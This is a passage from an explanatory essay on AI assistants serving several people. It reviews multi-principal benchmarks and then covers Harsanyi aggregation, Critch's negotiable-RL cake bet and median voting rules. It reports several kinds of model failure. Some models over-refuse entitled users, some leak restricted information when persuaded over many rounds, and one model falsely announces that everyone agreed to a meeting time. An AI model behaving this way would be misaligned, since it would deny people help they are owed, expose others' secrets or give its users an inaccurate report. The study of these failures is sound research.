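If the model should accept four requests, and it accepts three of those plus one it should have refused, it scores 2 × 3 / (4 + 4), or 75%. A separate score, execution accuracy, is the percentage of checkable requirements, such as a 100-word limit, that the finished work meets. A model can do well on one score and worse on the other. Grok 3 Mini scored 68.2 on choosing requests and 88.4 on carrying them out, while the small model Qwen3-4B scored 83.8 on choosing them and 57.9 on carrying them out.

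Nearly all the models did worse on execution when requests conflicted. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 86% to 62%, GPT-5.6 Sol from 94.2% to 86.8%, and GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, from 94.2% to 91.2%.

In the second task, the assistant controls access to restricted information. For example, an HR director and an engineer both ask what the company spends on salaries, but only the director is allowed to know. In some scenarios, people without permission try to persuade the assistant to reveal restricted information over several rounds of conversation. The privacy score is the percentage of unauthorised people who learn nothing restricted, and the utility score is the percentage of authorised people who get what they asked for. Yang and colleagues need both scores because an assistant that refused everyone would score 100 on privacy and 0 on utility.

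GPT-5.6 Sol comes fairly close to that kind of caution. It scored 99.9 on privacy but only 60.4 on utility, so it failed about two in five people who were entitled to an answer. Claude Sonnet 5 was more helpful but protected privacy less reliably. Its privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth, so an administrator who tested it with a single question would probably have thought it safe.

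In the third task, the assistant schedules a meeting. Half the scenarios reveal everyone's availability at the start, and in the other half the assistant has to ask. It succeeds if every required person can attend at the time it picks. In one failed attempt, a participant said that on Wednesday he could meet only at 11:00 or 14:00, but Llama 3 70B announced that everybody had agreed to meet on Wednesday at 10:30.

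Scheduling was the hardest task for most of the leading models. GLM-5.3 did best, with an overall success rate of 80.1%. Its rate was 85.2% when it had full information and 75.0% when it had to ask for it. Success rates also fell as groups grew from two people towards twenty.

| Model | Choosing requests | Carrying them out | Privacy | Utility | Meetings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 | 90.5 |
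| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 | 85.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 | 83.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 | 72.1 |

GLM-5.3 has the highest average of the 26 models, though summaries of the April version name a different model, which led at the time. The average hides differences in privacy and usefulness. A hospital might reasonably choose GPT-5.6 Sol for its privacy, even though Claude Sonnet 5 has a higher average. However, GLM-5.3 is close to GPT-5.6 Sol on privacy and far more useful.

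### How much of the difficulty comes from having several people?

Yang and colleagues reran the scenarios with a single speaker to test whether models fail because several people are involved or because the tasks are hard anyway. They did this with only four models, all older: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-30B.

The effect was clearest for meetings, where success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points when one organiser who could see everyone's calendar spoke for the whole group. The participants and their constraints stayed the same. GPT-5.2's success rate with full information rose from 63.0% to 94.4%, which eliminated about 85% of its failures. Across the four models and both kinds of scenario, the reduction in failures ranged from about half to 85%.

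Some of that gain may have little to do with keeping track of people. An organiser reading from calendars doesn't haggle or contradict anyone, whereas the simulated participants sometimes did. When Yang and colleagues used a weaker model to play the participants, the same assistants' success fell by 3 to 28 points.

On the first task, the controls suggest that scores fell under conflict partly because the requests were harder. GPT-5.2 scored 88.4% on compatible requests and 77.3% on conflicting ones. When it was given only one person's request from each scenario, it still scored 86.4% in the compatible scenarios and 77.7% in the conflicting ones, so the senior people's requests in the conflict scenarios were apparently harder to carry out even with nobody objecting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the same pattern. For the two weaker models, most or all of the drop disappeared when the other people's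 requests were removed, so the conflict itself seems to have lowered their scores.

The privacy results were mixed. All four models served authorised people better when nobody else was talking, and GPT-5.2's utility score rose from 60.3 to 99.5. But its privacy score fell from 100 to 68.1 when the only user was an unauthorised person. Yang and colleagues think the presence of legitimate users had served as a reminder of the policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score instead rose from 78.3 to 89.6. Having several principals clearly makes scheduling harder and makes models too quick to refuse, but it has no consistent effect on leaks.

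### Obeying a ranking and choosing among equals

Muses-Bench gives the model the ranking and checks whether the model obeys it. Yang and colleagues say they test compliance with stated policies, "not general preference aggregation". If Ana and Ben both have an authority level of 4 and want different launch dates, the instruction to follow the more senior person doesn't settle which date to choose, and a high score on this task doesn't show what the model would do.

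The meeting task does give people equal weight, but a time counts as a success if all the required people can make it. Suppose Ana and Ben can both attend at 8:00 or 11:00, but Ana prefers 8:00 and Ben prefers 11:00. An assistant that always chose Ana's time would have a perfect success rate.

Models can have difficulty following even a stated ranking when it conflicts with ordinary expectations. Yang and colleagues gave the highest authority to people with junior job titles and told the models that authority came from owning the task. Three of the four older models were unaffected, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's execution accuracy fell by 6.7 points. If a workplace names a junior employee as project lead, the model may still favour instructions from the director in the thread.

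*GroupTravelBench* (2026) comes closer to testing a choice among equals, because the agent has to write one travel plan for several people. Scores for group fairness fell from about 75% with two travellers to about 35% with six. Most models started planning without negotiating. They often hadn't gathered enough information about each traveller's preferences to detect a conflict, the same problem that Cleo's silence created in ChatGPT's group chats.

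### Who asked for what?

An assistant can't weigh people's wishes fairly if it mixes up who wants what. In *GroupMemBench*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested whether memory systems, which store information from past conversations for a model to look up, could keep track of speakers in long workplace discussions. They generated the discussions with GPT-5 and assigned each test question to a particular person, since the right answer can depend on who is asking. For example, "token" may mean a piece of text to one colleague and a login credential to another.

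The best system answered 46.0% of the questions correctly. On questions about decisions that had changed, no system answered more than 27.1% correctly. A plain keyword search averaged 43.2%, which beat four of the five systems designed for AI agents. Those systems condense conversations into separate facts, and they can lose track of who said something or which message it answered. If Ana sets the launch for 3 March and Ben later gets the team to agree to 10 March, a system may store both dates without recording that 10 March replaced 3 March.

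These scores exaggerate how often such systems fail in daily use, because the researchers kept only questions that a basic search-and-answer system had got wrong. The scores are more useful for comparing designs. *SpeakerMem-R1* (2026) proposes a memory organised by speaker, which keeps each message attached to its author.

How an application groups requests into messages may also affect whose request a model follows. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models pairs of instructions that no reply could satisfy together, such as two ways of writing the same field name. When both instructions were in one message, the models followed the first 72% to 95% of the time. When the instructions were in separate messages, this preference for the first was much weaker, and the models followed the later one more often in 16 of 26 model settings. At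 most 2.92% of the replies mentioned the conflict or hedged.

The instructions in this study came from sources such as a user and a saved note, not from two people. If models treat people's requests the same way, whether the assistant follows Ana's request could depend on whether the application puts it in the same message as Ben's. Neither of them would see how the application had arranged their requests, and the assistant would seldom point out that they disagreed.

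### Leaks among colleagues who get along

Information can reach the wrong person without anyone trying to extract it. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) contains 265 scenarios in which cooperative colleagues share a system of AI agents, and every task can be completed without revealing anything improper. Each fact has one label for whether the system should use it for the task and another for which people may know it. To schedule a meeting, for example, the system needs the fact that Ben is busy from 10:00 to 11:00, but not the fact that he has a medical appointment. HR is allowed to know about the appointment, but the meeting's organiser isn't.

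The researchers tested eight models in three layouts. In one, a single agent held everybody's information. In the other two, each person had their own agent, and the agents communicated either through a coordinator or directly with each other. On average, the single agent used or passed on 36.8% of the facts that were inappropriate for the task, compared with 26.4% through a coordinator and 19.0% when the agents communicated directly.

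Giving each person a separate agent also kept useful facts apart. Claude Fable 5.1 gathered 98.7% of the facts it needed as a single agent but only 67.5% when each person had their own agent, and its rate of correct decisions fell from 83.3% to 71.1%. In *Worse Together* (2026), teams with one agent per user also did worse than a single agent at dividing a limited budget among eight or sixteen people.

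Between 79.6% and 100% of runs failed in some way, but a single leaked or missing fact was enough to fail a run. All the single-agent runs failed automatically, because Gupta and colleagues assumed that a shared agent exposes everything it knows to all its users. This unfairly fails an agent that knows a secret but doesn't reveal it. Some of the benchmark's labels for who may see a fact are also debatable, since human reviewers agreed with them in only 80.6% of cases.

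The rate of sharing varied widely by type of fact. In the single-agent layout, GPT-5.6 Sol shared 0.2% of personal details that had nothing to do with the task. It shared 35.7% of private details attached to a useful fact, such as the reason Ben is busy, and 42.9% of facts that looked relevant but shouldn't have affected the decision. The model could evidently recognise unrelated gossip, but it was much worse at removing a private detail from a sentence that was otherwise useful.

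GPT-5.6 Sol's agents gathered 14 to 25 percentage points more of the facts they needed when they had a shared memory as well as their private ones. They also sent fewer messages containing facts they shouldn't have shared, but the leaks had largely moved to the shared memory, which any colleague's agent could read. The share of restricted facts that reached the wrong person rose from 15–28%, depending on the privacy instructions, to 36–50%.

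### Loyal to one person while talking to another

Many agents serve one principal while talking to somebody else, such as a buyer or a company's complaints department. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested 13 models in this position. In one example, an agent sells a used car for an owner who is asking $15,000 and would accept $12,000, but wants to keep the lower figure secret. The agent fails if it reveals the figure, gives in to pressure, hints that the owner is eager to sell, or writes the secret into an advertisement. Other scenarios test whether the agent mishandles a third person's secrets or refuses the owner's reasonable requests, such as a request to summarise the owner's notes.

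Nine models failed in fewer than 20% of cases, and GLM-4.6 failed in 46%. GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B failed in 54% to 75%, almost always by refusing legitimate requests. These three leaked in only 3% of cases, so they would have ranked as the most loyal if the test had counted only leaks.

Li and Shi then wrote a prompt of seven rules, including one to treat the other party as an unverifiable stranger. The prompt cut Qwen3-32B's failures from 25% to 12%, but it did not improve the most cautious models overall and sometimes made them worse. It also sometimes led the agent to treat its own principal as the stranger. On 12 scenarios chosen to provoke this mistake, the agent made it nine times, but only three times when Li and Shi labelled each message to show whether the principal or somebody else would read the reply. Shared assistants could also use such labels, which are easy to add.

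None of the methods Li and Shi tried, including further training of smaller models, achieved low rates of both leaks and needless refusals. They think this trade-off is inherent in the problem, but their experiments show only that several methods failed to avoid it, not that every method must. They didn't test the same models with no other party present, so the refusals may partly reflect general caution. The other parties in the tests were language models. Li works at Pine AI, which sells an agent that negotiates for its customers.

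The seven rules would work poorly for a shared assistant. If Ana and Ben are both principals, an assistant that treats Ben as a stranger to protect Ana favors her over him.

### Moving the checks outside the model

If a model sometimes forgets who may see what, ordinary software can check instead, much as Anthropic's gateway enforces Claude Tag's channel permissions. Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, built such a system for several users and tried it on two of the Muses-Bench tasks. It has four stages:

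1. A program reads the organisation's policy and records what each person may see.
2. A language model plans how to treat each person, for example by granting a request or refusing it and offering other help. It can't change anyone's permissions or rank.
3. A separate copy of the model writes a reply to each person, without seeing the other people's conversations.
4. Another program searches each reply for protected text and substitutes a refusal if it finds any that the recipient may not see.

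The privacy score was a perfect 1.000 with all four models that Fan and colleagues tried. Utility also rose, from 0.597 to 0.989 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 0.257 to 0.589 for the much weaker GPT-4.1 nano. GPT-4.1 nano's accuracy on conflicting instructions rose from 31% to 78%.

The perfect privacy score is weaker evidence of privacy than it seems, because the program in the last stage searches for the same protected text that the researchers used to detect leaks. The program therefore replaced any reply that would have counted as a leak before it was scored. If the protected text is "$1.94 million", a reply containing "just under two million dollars" could pass both the check and the test. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that disguised leaks could get through and suggest stronger methods of tracking information.

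Separate replies improved usefulness but barely improved privacy. Before the final check, DeepSeek's separate replies had a privacy score of 0.932, compared with 0.926 without the system. The final check, a text search, stopped the leaks. The system used about five times as many tokens (the units of text that models process), but its replies took slightly less time because the copies worked in parallel.

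Harness-MU largely serves several people by giving each a separate reply, which avoids much of the problem of joint outputs. Fan and colleagues didn't test it on the meeting task, where everybody has to accept the same time. They also kept some conflicts that separate replies make unnecessary. For example, under their planning prompt, if one person wants a text to end with "Yours sincerely" and another wants "Best regards", the senior person's choice wins, even though each will get their own text.

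The formula also requires the assistant to meet every core goal of everyone at the highest rank. If Ana and Ben share that rank, and Ana's core goal is to keep the living room at 19 degrees while Ben's is to keep it at 22, no action satisfies the formula.

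## Pareto-optimal policies for principals who disagree

The weighted sum that Yang and colleagues use to define an assistant's job comes from economics, where John Harsanyi gave the classic argument for it in 1955. Harsanyi's theorem has three premises:

- Each person ranks risky options by expected utility, the average of an option's possible utilities weighted by their probabilities.
- Whoever chooses for the group also ranks options by expected utility.
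- If everyone in the group is indifferent between two options, the chooser is indifferent too.

The chooser's utility must therefore be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, up to a constant. With slightly stronger premises about unanimity, none of the weights is negative. The theorem doesn't determine the weights.

Allowing risky options changes the earlier choice among four dinners. Ana, Ben and Cleo rated restaurant X at 10, 10 and 0, restaurant Z at 0, 2 and 10, and restaurant W at 5 each. If the ratings measure utility, an assistant that tosses a coin between X and Z gives the three friends expected ratings of 5, 6 and 5, which is better than W for Ben and no worse for the others. W is therefore Pareto-optimal only if the assistant has to name one restaurant, and no weighted sum selects it. After the toss, though, either Ana or Cleo will be at a dinner they rated 0.

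Harsanyi also assumed that everyone agrees on the probabilities. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) calls this rather restrictive, because much disagreement comes from different beliefs. Ana and Ben may both want the product launch to succeed, but Ana expects the client to leave if the launch is delayed, while Ben expects the software to fail if it isn't.

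### A bet on a cake

Andrew Critch worked out what an agent should do for principals with different beliefs. He proved the main result in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) and presented it again later that year in *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017). Both papers use the example of a robot that divides a cake between its two owners.

The owners, Ana and Ben, each value no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Ana is 90% sure it will be red and Ben is 90% sure it will be green. An even split is worth 20 to each. The robot could instead give the whole cake to Ana if it is red and to Ben if it is green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, so before they see the cake, both prefer this bet to sharing.

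A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a fixed-weight sum of the owners' utilities can't carry out the bet. The cake's colour doesn't affect either owner's utility, so the robot has no reason to treat red and green differently. If the weights add up to 1, it gives Ana the whole cake when her weight is above two-thirds, gives it to Ben when hers is below one-third, and splits it in between. At either threshold, the robot could use the colour to break the tie, but Critch and Russell show that one owner would still expect no more than 20.

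### How the weights shift

To make the bet possible, the robot has to change the weights as it learns. At each step $i$, a Pareto-optimal policy chooses the action (or random mix of actions) $\alpha$ that maximises

$$w_1\,P_1(o_{\le i}\mid \mathrm{do}(a_{<i}))\,E_1[U_1\mid h_i,\alpha]\;+\;w_2\,P_2(o_{\le i}\mid \mathrm{do}(a_{<i}))\,E_2[U_2\mid h_i,\alpha]$$

- $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the two people's starting weights, which are at least 0 and add up to 1.
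- $o_{\le i}$ is everything the agent has observed so far, $a_{<i}$ is everything it has already done, and $h_i$ is the two together.
- $P_1(o_{\le i}\mid \mathrm{do}(a_{<i}))$ is the probability that the first person's original beliefs gave to those observations. The "do" takes the agent's past actions as given, so nobody gains weight by predicting what the agent itself would choose.
- $E_1[U_1\mid h_i,\alpha]$ is the first person's expected utility, by that person's own updated beliefs, if the agent chooses $\alpha$ now and follows the policy afterwards.
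- $P_2$, $E_2$ and $U_2$ are the same quantities for the second person.

Each person's current weight is therefore their starting weight times the probability they gave to what has happened. If Ana and Ben both start at 0.5 and the cake turns out to be red, Ana's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Ben's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1.

| Robot's choice after seeing red | Ana's part | Ben's part | Score |
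|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cake to Ana | 0.9 × 30 | 0.1 × 0 | 27 |
| Half each | 0.9 × 20 | 0.1 × 20 | 20 |
| Whole cake to Ben | 0.9 × 0 | 0.1 × 30 | 3 |

Ana gets the whole cake. If she and Ben had each been only 60% sure of the colour they predicted, a red cake would have moved the weights to 0.6 for Ana and 0.4 for Ben. The robot would then have split the cake, because sharing would have scored 20 and giving Ana everything only 18. A small disagreement about the colour doesn't justify a bet here, because each person values the second half of the cake less than the first.

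The proof takes three steps.

1. The agent may toss a coin at the start to decide which of two policies to follow. The pairs of expected utilities that it can offer Ana and Ben therefore form a shape without dents. Every Pareto-optimal pair lies on the outer edge, where a straight line can touch the shape without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives two weights, and the policy maximises the weighted sum of Ana's expected utility by her beliefs and Ben's by his.
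2. Now imagine a hidden coin that lands on "Ana" with probability $w_1$. If it does, the world works as Ana believes and only her utility counts. Otherwise the world works as Ben believes and only his counts. The expected utility in this imaginary world equals the weighted sum from step 1, so a policy that is best for one imaginary owner is Pareto-optimal for the two real ones (as long as both weights are above zero).
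3. The agent can't see the coin, but it can make inferences about it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the coin landed on "Ana" is proportional to $w_1$ times the probability that Ana's beliefs gave to the observations. These probabilities are the shifting weights in the formula.

When Ana and Ben have the same beliefs, $P_1$ and $P_2$ are always equal, so the weights stay at their starting values and the result is Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum. This happens in the flat if the residents disagree only about whether 19 or 22 degrees is more comfortable.

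Critch acknowledges that the hidden coin is a fiction that ties how the world works to whose values are correct. Ana gets the cake because both principals preferred a plan that rewarded a correct guess, not because her skill at guessing colours makes her more deserving of it.

### A robot on a frozen lake

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) implemented the theorem in a program in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*. Their agent moves around a grid called FrozenLake, which has one goal for each principal. Ana wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds, while Ben wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that the ice makes 20% of moves go astray. The program treats the hidden coin as another unknown to estimate and plans a route accordingly.

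In the first run, Ana was right about the ice. The robot started towards Ben's goal, made eight successful moves, then turned at the ninth frame and went to Ana's. Ben would have given eight successes in a row a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 17%, while Ana would have given them 100%. If the two had started with equal weights, Ben's weight would have fallen to about 14% by then.

In the second run the ice was slippery and the first move failed. Ana had given that a probability of zero, so her weight dropped to zero. It could never recover, because the formula multiplies all later evidence by zero. Anyone who relies on such an agent should therefore avoid claiming certainty. A designer could also build in a small chance that each person's model is wrong.

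Desai and colleagues then ran 100 simulations from each point on the route to estimate how each run would look to the person who was losing. Ben would have expected a good result until the robot turned, when his expectations would have fallen sharply. Ana would have known after one move that the robot would never reach her goal. The experiment confirms that the program settles bets as the theorem requires, but it involved no human principals who might have objected.

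Reviewers for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper in 2018, made several criticisms in their published reviews. One wanted more experiments, and another argued that the agent doesn't do reinforcement learning, since it plans from models it already has instead of learning from rewards.

### What the formula needs from people

Somebody still has to choose the starting weights. In the cake example, any starting weight for Ana between about 0.18 and 0.82 leads to the same bet. Outside that range, the robot favours the same owner whatever the colour.

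| Ana's starting weight | If the cake is red | If the cake is green | Ana expects | Ben expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | All to Ana | All to Ben | 27 | 27 |
| 0.90 | All to Ana | Half each | 29 | 18 |
| 0.96 | All to Ana | All to Ana | 30 | 0 |

All three policies are Pareto-optimal, but Ben would rather share the cake evenly than accept the second or third. Critch similarly notes that a policy serving only one of two nations can be Pareto-optimal, yet the other nation would never agree to it. He suggests that a fuller theory should account for each party's best alternative to an agreement. The problem remains when each principal trains their own agent, the case considered in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), because those agents then have to bargain over which Pareto-optimal outcome to accept.

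Equal starting weights mean little unless Ana's and Ben's utilities use comparable units. If Ben multiplied his scores for half a cake and a whole cake by five, to 100 and 150, the robot would split a red cake instead of giving it all to Ana. Multiplying his starting weight by five would have the same effect. The theorem holds for any choice of units, but the units affect which Pareto-optimal policy equal weights select.

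The Nash product rule from the dinner example could help with both problems. It needs a zero point, which can be the even split that Ana and Ben would otherwise settle for. The bet gives each of them a gain of 7 over the 20 they would get from that split, and no other policy the robot could follow gives a higher product of gains. Ana and Ben still have to agree on the fallback, and Critch warns that someone might exaggerate the value of their alternative to get a larger weight.

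The robot also needs to know what Ana and Ben believe, but a NeurIPS reviewer thought people might be unwilling or unable to state their beliefs precisely enough. If Ana and Ben can each say only that they are between 60% and 90% sure of their colour, Ana's weight after a red cake could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9. At 0.6 the robot should split the cake, and at 0.9 it should give Ana all of it. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) studies groups whose members hold several probability estimates at once. Its weakened unanimity principle requires the group to hold a set of estimates too, including one for each combination of the members' own. This respects everyone's uncertainty, but it wouldn't give the robot a single number.

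### After somebody loses the bet

A shared assistant may make decisions for years, so modest differences in forecasting can add up. Suppose Ana puts the chance of frost on any winter night at 60% and Ben puts it at 40%, and both treat each night as independent. If 18 of the next 30 nights bring frost, that record was about eleven times as probable under Ana's beliefs as under Ben's, so equal weights of 50% become 92% and 8%. A policy of this kind could then count her wish for 19 degrees more than eleven times as heavily as his wish for 22, even though Ben's somewhat worse forecasts have no bearing on how cold he gets at his desk. The result also conflicts with treating the two equally over time.

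A guaranteed minimum of influence might not help the loser much. If the robot never let Ben's weight fall below 25%, Ana's could still reach 75%, which is above the two-thirds she needs to get all of the red cake. Guaranteeing Ben a slice of the cake would protect him better.

The loser may also stop cooperating. When the red cake arrives, Ben knows he will get nothing, so he has good reason to ask for half. Refusing him is still Pareto-optimal, since Ana would lose whatever he gained. Critch and Russell think that contracts which settle bets openly could help more negotiations succeed, but only if both sides still honour the deal once they know who has won. They leave the case where principals keep some control over the agent to later work.

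Most everyday products belong to that case. Ben can redirect Claude in a Slack thread or tell the speaker to turn up the heat. A policy that relies on Ben accepting his loss would need some way to stop him from overriding it, and few people would want a household assistant that ignored them because they made a wrong forecast last winter. A NeurIPS reviewer doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, because they often prefer a fairer result to an efficient one that favours somebody else.

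### When people agree for opposite reasons

Ana and Ben both prefer the bet to an even split, but only because they disagree about the colour. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity". *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) describes a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some hope the bridge will end their traditional way of life and expect that it will. The others want to keep that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. According to Mongin, their agreement gives an outside observer no reason to support the bridge, because the two groups want it for contradictory reasons.

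Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler give a starker example. Two gentlemen agree to a duel, and each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing (fatally) at −5, so each must be more than 83% sure of winning. They can't both be right, and whoever wins, their combined value is −4, compared with 0 if they don't fight.

The cake bet has the same flaw. If the two people's utility scales are comparable, the bet produces 30 units of utility in total and the even split produces 40, whatever colour the cake turns out to be. Each person expects 7 more units from the bet than from the split only because their forecasts conflict.

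People can also agree on a decision rule for bad reasons. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment all back a two-thirds voting rule because each side expects to have more than two-thirds of the votes. Colleagues who unanimously adopt a precedence rule for their shared assistant may likewise each expect it to favour them.

Critch and Russell can reply that they describe what two owners would accept, and that a neutral judge's opinion of the deal is a separate matter. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler argue only that society shouldn't use the gentlemen's agreement to justify the duel, not that society should stop it. In *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading Motivated by Differences in Beliefs*, Duffie (2014) asks why society should stop two investors in financial markets from betting if both know that only their beliefs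 differ, and if nobody else bears the cost. *Regulation based on differences in beliefs* sets out three conditions that a consistent regulator might be expected to meet, such as never objecting to trades between people with identical beliefs, and proves that the only policy meeting all three is to allow every trade.

These replies are convincing when Ana and Ben understand the wager and ask for it. The assistant that hands over the cake is then like a friend who holds the stakes. The replies are much less convincing when a company builds shifting weights into a product. Customers who agree to share a thermostat haven't thereby agreed to bet on the weather, and they may never learn that their forecasts affect how much their wishes count. The company would also have to infer most of those forecasts from what people say.

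### Separating bets from good deals

Refusing every plan that involves different beliefs would be too strict. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a test that allows many of these plans. Everyone must prefer the plan given their own beliefs, and there must be at least one belief that they could all hold and still prefer the plan.

The cake bet fails the test because Ana gains from it only if the chance of red is above two-thirds, and Ben gains only if it is below one-third. A start-up deal in their paper passes because it doesn't depend on the two sides having different beliefs. The founder, Agnes, thinks the start-up has a 90% chance of success, and her investor, Barry, puts the chance at 30%. Barry would risk $1 million for half of a $10 million profit. Even by his own estimate, he expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1, or $0.8 million, and Agnes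 avoids risking her own money.

This test would suit a shared assistant well, because it depends only on people's utilities, not their actual beliefs. Ana and Ben might disagree about how much money a night-time heating schedule will save but both be glad to try it for a month. If both would still want the trial under some shared estimate of the savings, the assistant can recommend it without deciding who is right.

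Mongin would also reject some agreements that involve no uncertainty. In a second version of the bridge example, everyone knows that the bridge will disrupt the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group wants only the disruption and the other only the comfort, but each thinks the bridge is worth having overall. Mongin holds that this agreement is spurious too. That seems too strict for everyday compromises. If Ana picks a restaurant for its food and Ben puts up with the food because the restaurant is quiet, they have good reason to book it. Neither is mistaken about the restaurant, whereas in the cake bet their forecasts can't both be right.

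### One belief for the whole group

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's solution requires the group to follow unanimous indifference only where everyone agrees on the relevant probabilities. They prove that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and its beliefs a weighted average of their beliefs. With equal weights, Ana and Ben's robot would put the chance of red at 50% and split the cake whatever its colour.

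Applying unanimity to every choice, including bets, causes a deeper problem. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) cites earlier proofs that when people's beliefs differ, a group with a single belief and a single utility function can respect every unanimous preference only by making one person a dictator. Its own theorem extends the problem to more flexible kinds of group preference. Critch and Russell's agent avoids the earlier result because it keeps each person's utility tied to that person's beliefs instead of forming one belief separate from its values. This is also why people whose forecasts are correct gain influence.

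Averaging has its own weakness when people know different things. Mongin illustrates this with an urn of many black balls and a few white ones. Say 10% are white. Ana and Ben each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. If both balls are white, each of them thinks there is a 90% chance that the other's was black, so both are 90% sure that they drew an odd number of white balls between them. Any average of their beliefs is also 90%. But an assistant that knows how they reached their answers can work out that both balls were white, so the number is certainly even.

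*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises a related objection, that the restricted rule can force a group to act on an agreement everyone would abandon after pooling what they know. Critch and Russell's theorem assumes that people still disagree after learning each other's beliefs, which often won't be true of Ana and Ben. Ana may be sure of a red cake because she phoned the bakery, and Ben would probably drop the bet once he heard about the call. An assistant that is free to share what each has told it should therefore get them to compare evidence before offering to settle anything by a bet.

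## Assistance games in which people can mislead the assistant

Critch's formula assumes that people's preferences are known. A real assistant has to learn them from what people do and say, and people who know that their answers will affect the outcome may have a reason to mislead it.

An *assistance game* is a mathematical model of an assistant that starts out not knowing what its user wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined it as a game between one person and one robot. The person knows how much each outcome is worth, while the robot has only probabilities for what the person might want, which it updates as it watches the person act. Both players' scores come from the person's true reward, so both gain when the person teaches the robot what they want.

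In an example based on theirs, Ana values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. She makes two items by hand, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If Ana considered only her own two items, she would make two paperclips. The robot would conclude that she clearly prefers paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8 to her. She can give the robot better information by making one of each instead. Her own items are then worth 0.04 less, but a robot that infers that she is nearly indifferent will make 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

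Most work on these games still involves only one person. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scaled the games up to building houses in Minecraft, with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals, and its assistant reduced the number of actions human players needed. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) also has one human and one robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested extending the model to groups with competing objectives, and two papers from 2020 pursued this idea.

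### Why a second person changes the game

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) gives the robot several principals and has it maximise a combination of their rewards. Each person cares only about their own reward, so nobody shares the robot's goal exactly. Ana could depart from her natural choice in order to inform a robot that served only her, but when the robot also serves Ben, she can do the same to misinform it.

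Suppose Ana likes the living room at 18 degrees, Cleo at 20 and Ben at 22. The assistant asks all three for their ideal temperature and sets the thermostat to the mean, which is 20 if everyone is honest. If Ben claims to want 28 and the others are honest, the mean rises to 22, the temperature he wants.

Ana can respond by claiming 12, which brings the mean back to 20. The room is then the same temperature as when everyone told the truth, but the assistant is now badly wrong about what two of the three people like. Honest people can also end up having to misreport. If the thermostat accepts only claims between 5 and 30 degrees, Ana can claim 5 and Ben 30, and Cleo must then claim 25 to keep the room at 20.

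A better rule is to take the median, the middle report when the assistant puts them in order.

| Ben's report | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 22 (the truth) | 20 | 20 |
| 28 | 22 | 20 |
| 19 | 19 | 19 |

Ben's ideal is already above the median, so claiming a higher temperature changes nothing. He can move the median only by claiming less than 20, which makes the room colder. Ana can move it only by claiming more than 20, which makes the room warmer, and Cleo already has her ideal. Economists call a rule *strategyproof* if nobody can do better by lying than by telling the truth, whatever the others report.

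With only two residents, Ana at 19 and Ben at 22, there is no middle report. The assistant can add a fixed vote, say for 20, and take the median of the three numbers. Neither resident can then gain by lying. But the room will be at 20 whenever one resident wants it cooler than 20 and the other wants it warmer, so whoever chooses the fixed vote has a lot of power.

The median also doesn't account for how far the chosen temperature is from the ideals of those who wanted something else. If Ana and Cleo both want 18 degrees and Ben wants 24, the median is 18, six degrees from Ben's ideal. If each person's discomfort is the square of the distance from their ideal, total discomfort is 36 at the median and 24 at the mean of 20 degrees. The assistant avoids the mean because Ben could exploit it by exaggerating his preference, so in this case he is less comfortable than he would be under the mean,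 even though he reported honestly.

### What the median needs

The argument for the median assumes that everyone's preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that each person has one ideal temperature and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. In 1980 Hervé Moulin showed that median rules are strategyproof under this assumption, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains.

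Suppose Ben's preferences have two peaks. He likes 22 best, but his second choice is 18, because at 18 he gives up on staying home and works in a warm library. At 20 he stays at home and is slightly cold all day. If he honestly reports 22, the median is 20, his worst outcome. If he claims 18, the median of the reports (18, 18 and 20) is 18, which he prefers to 20.

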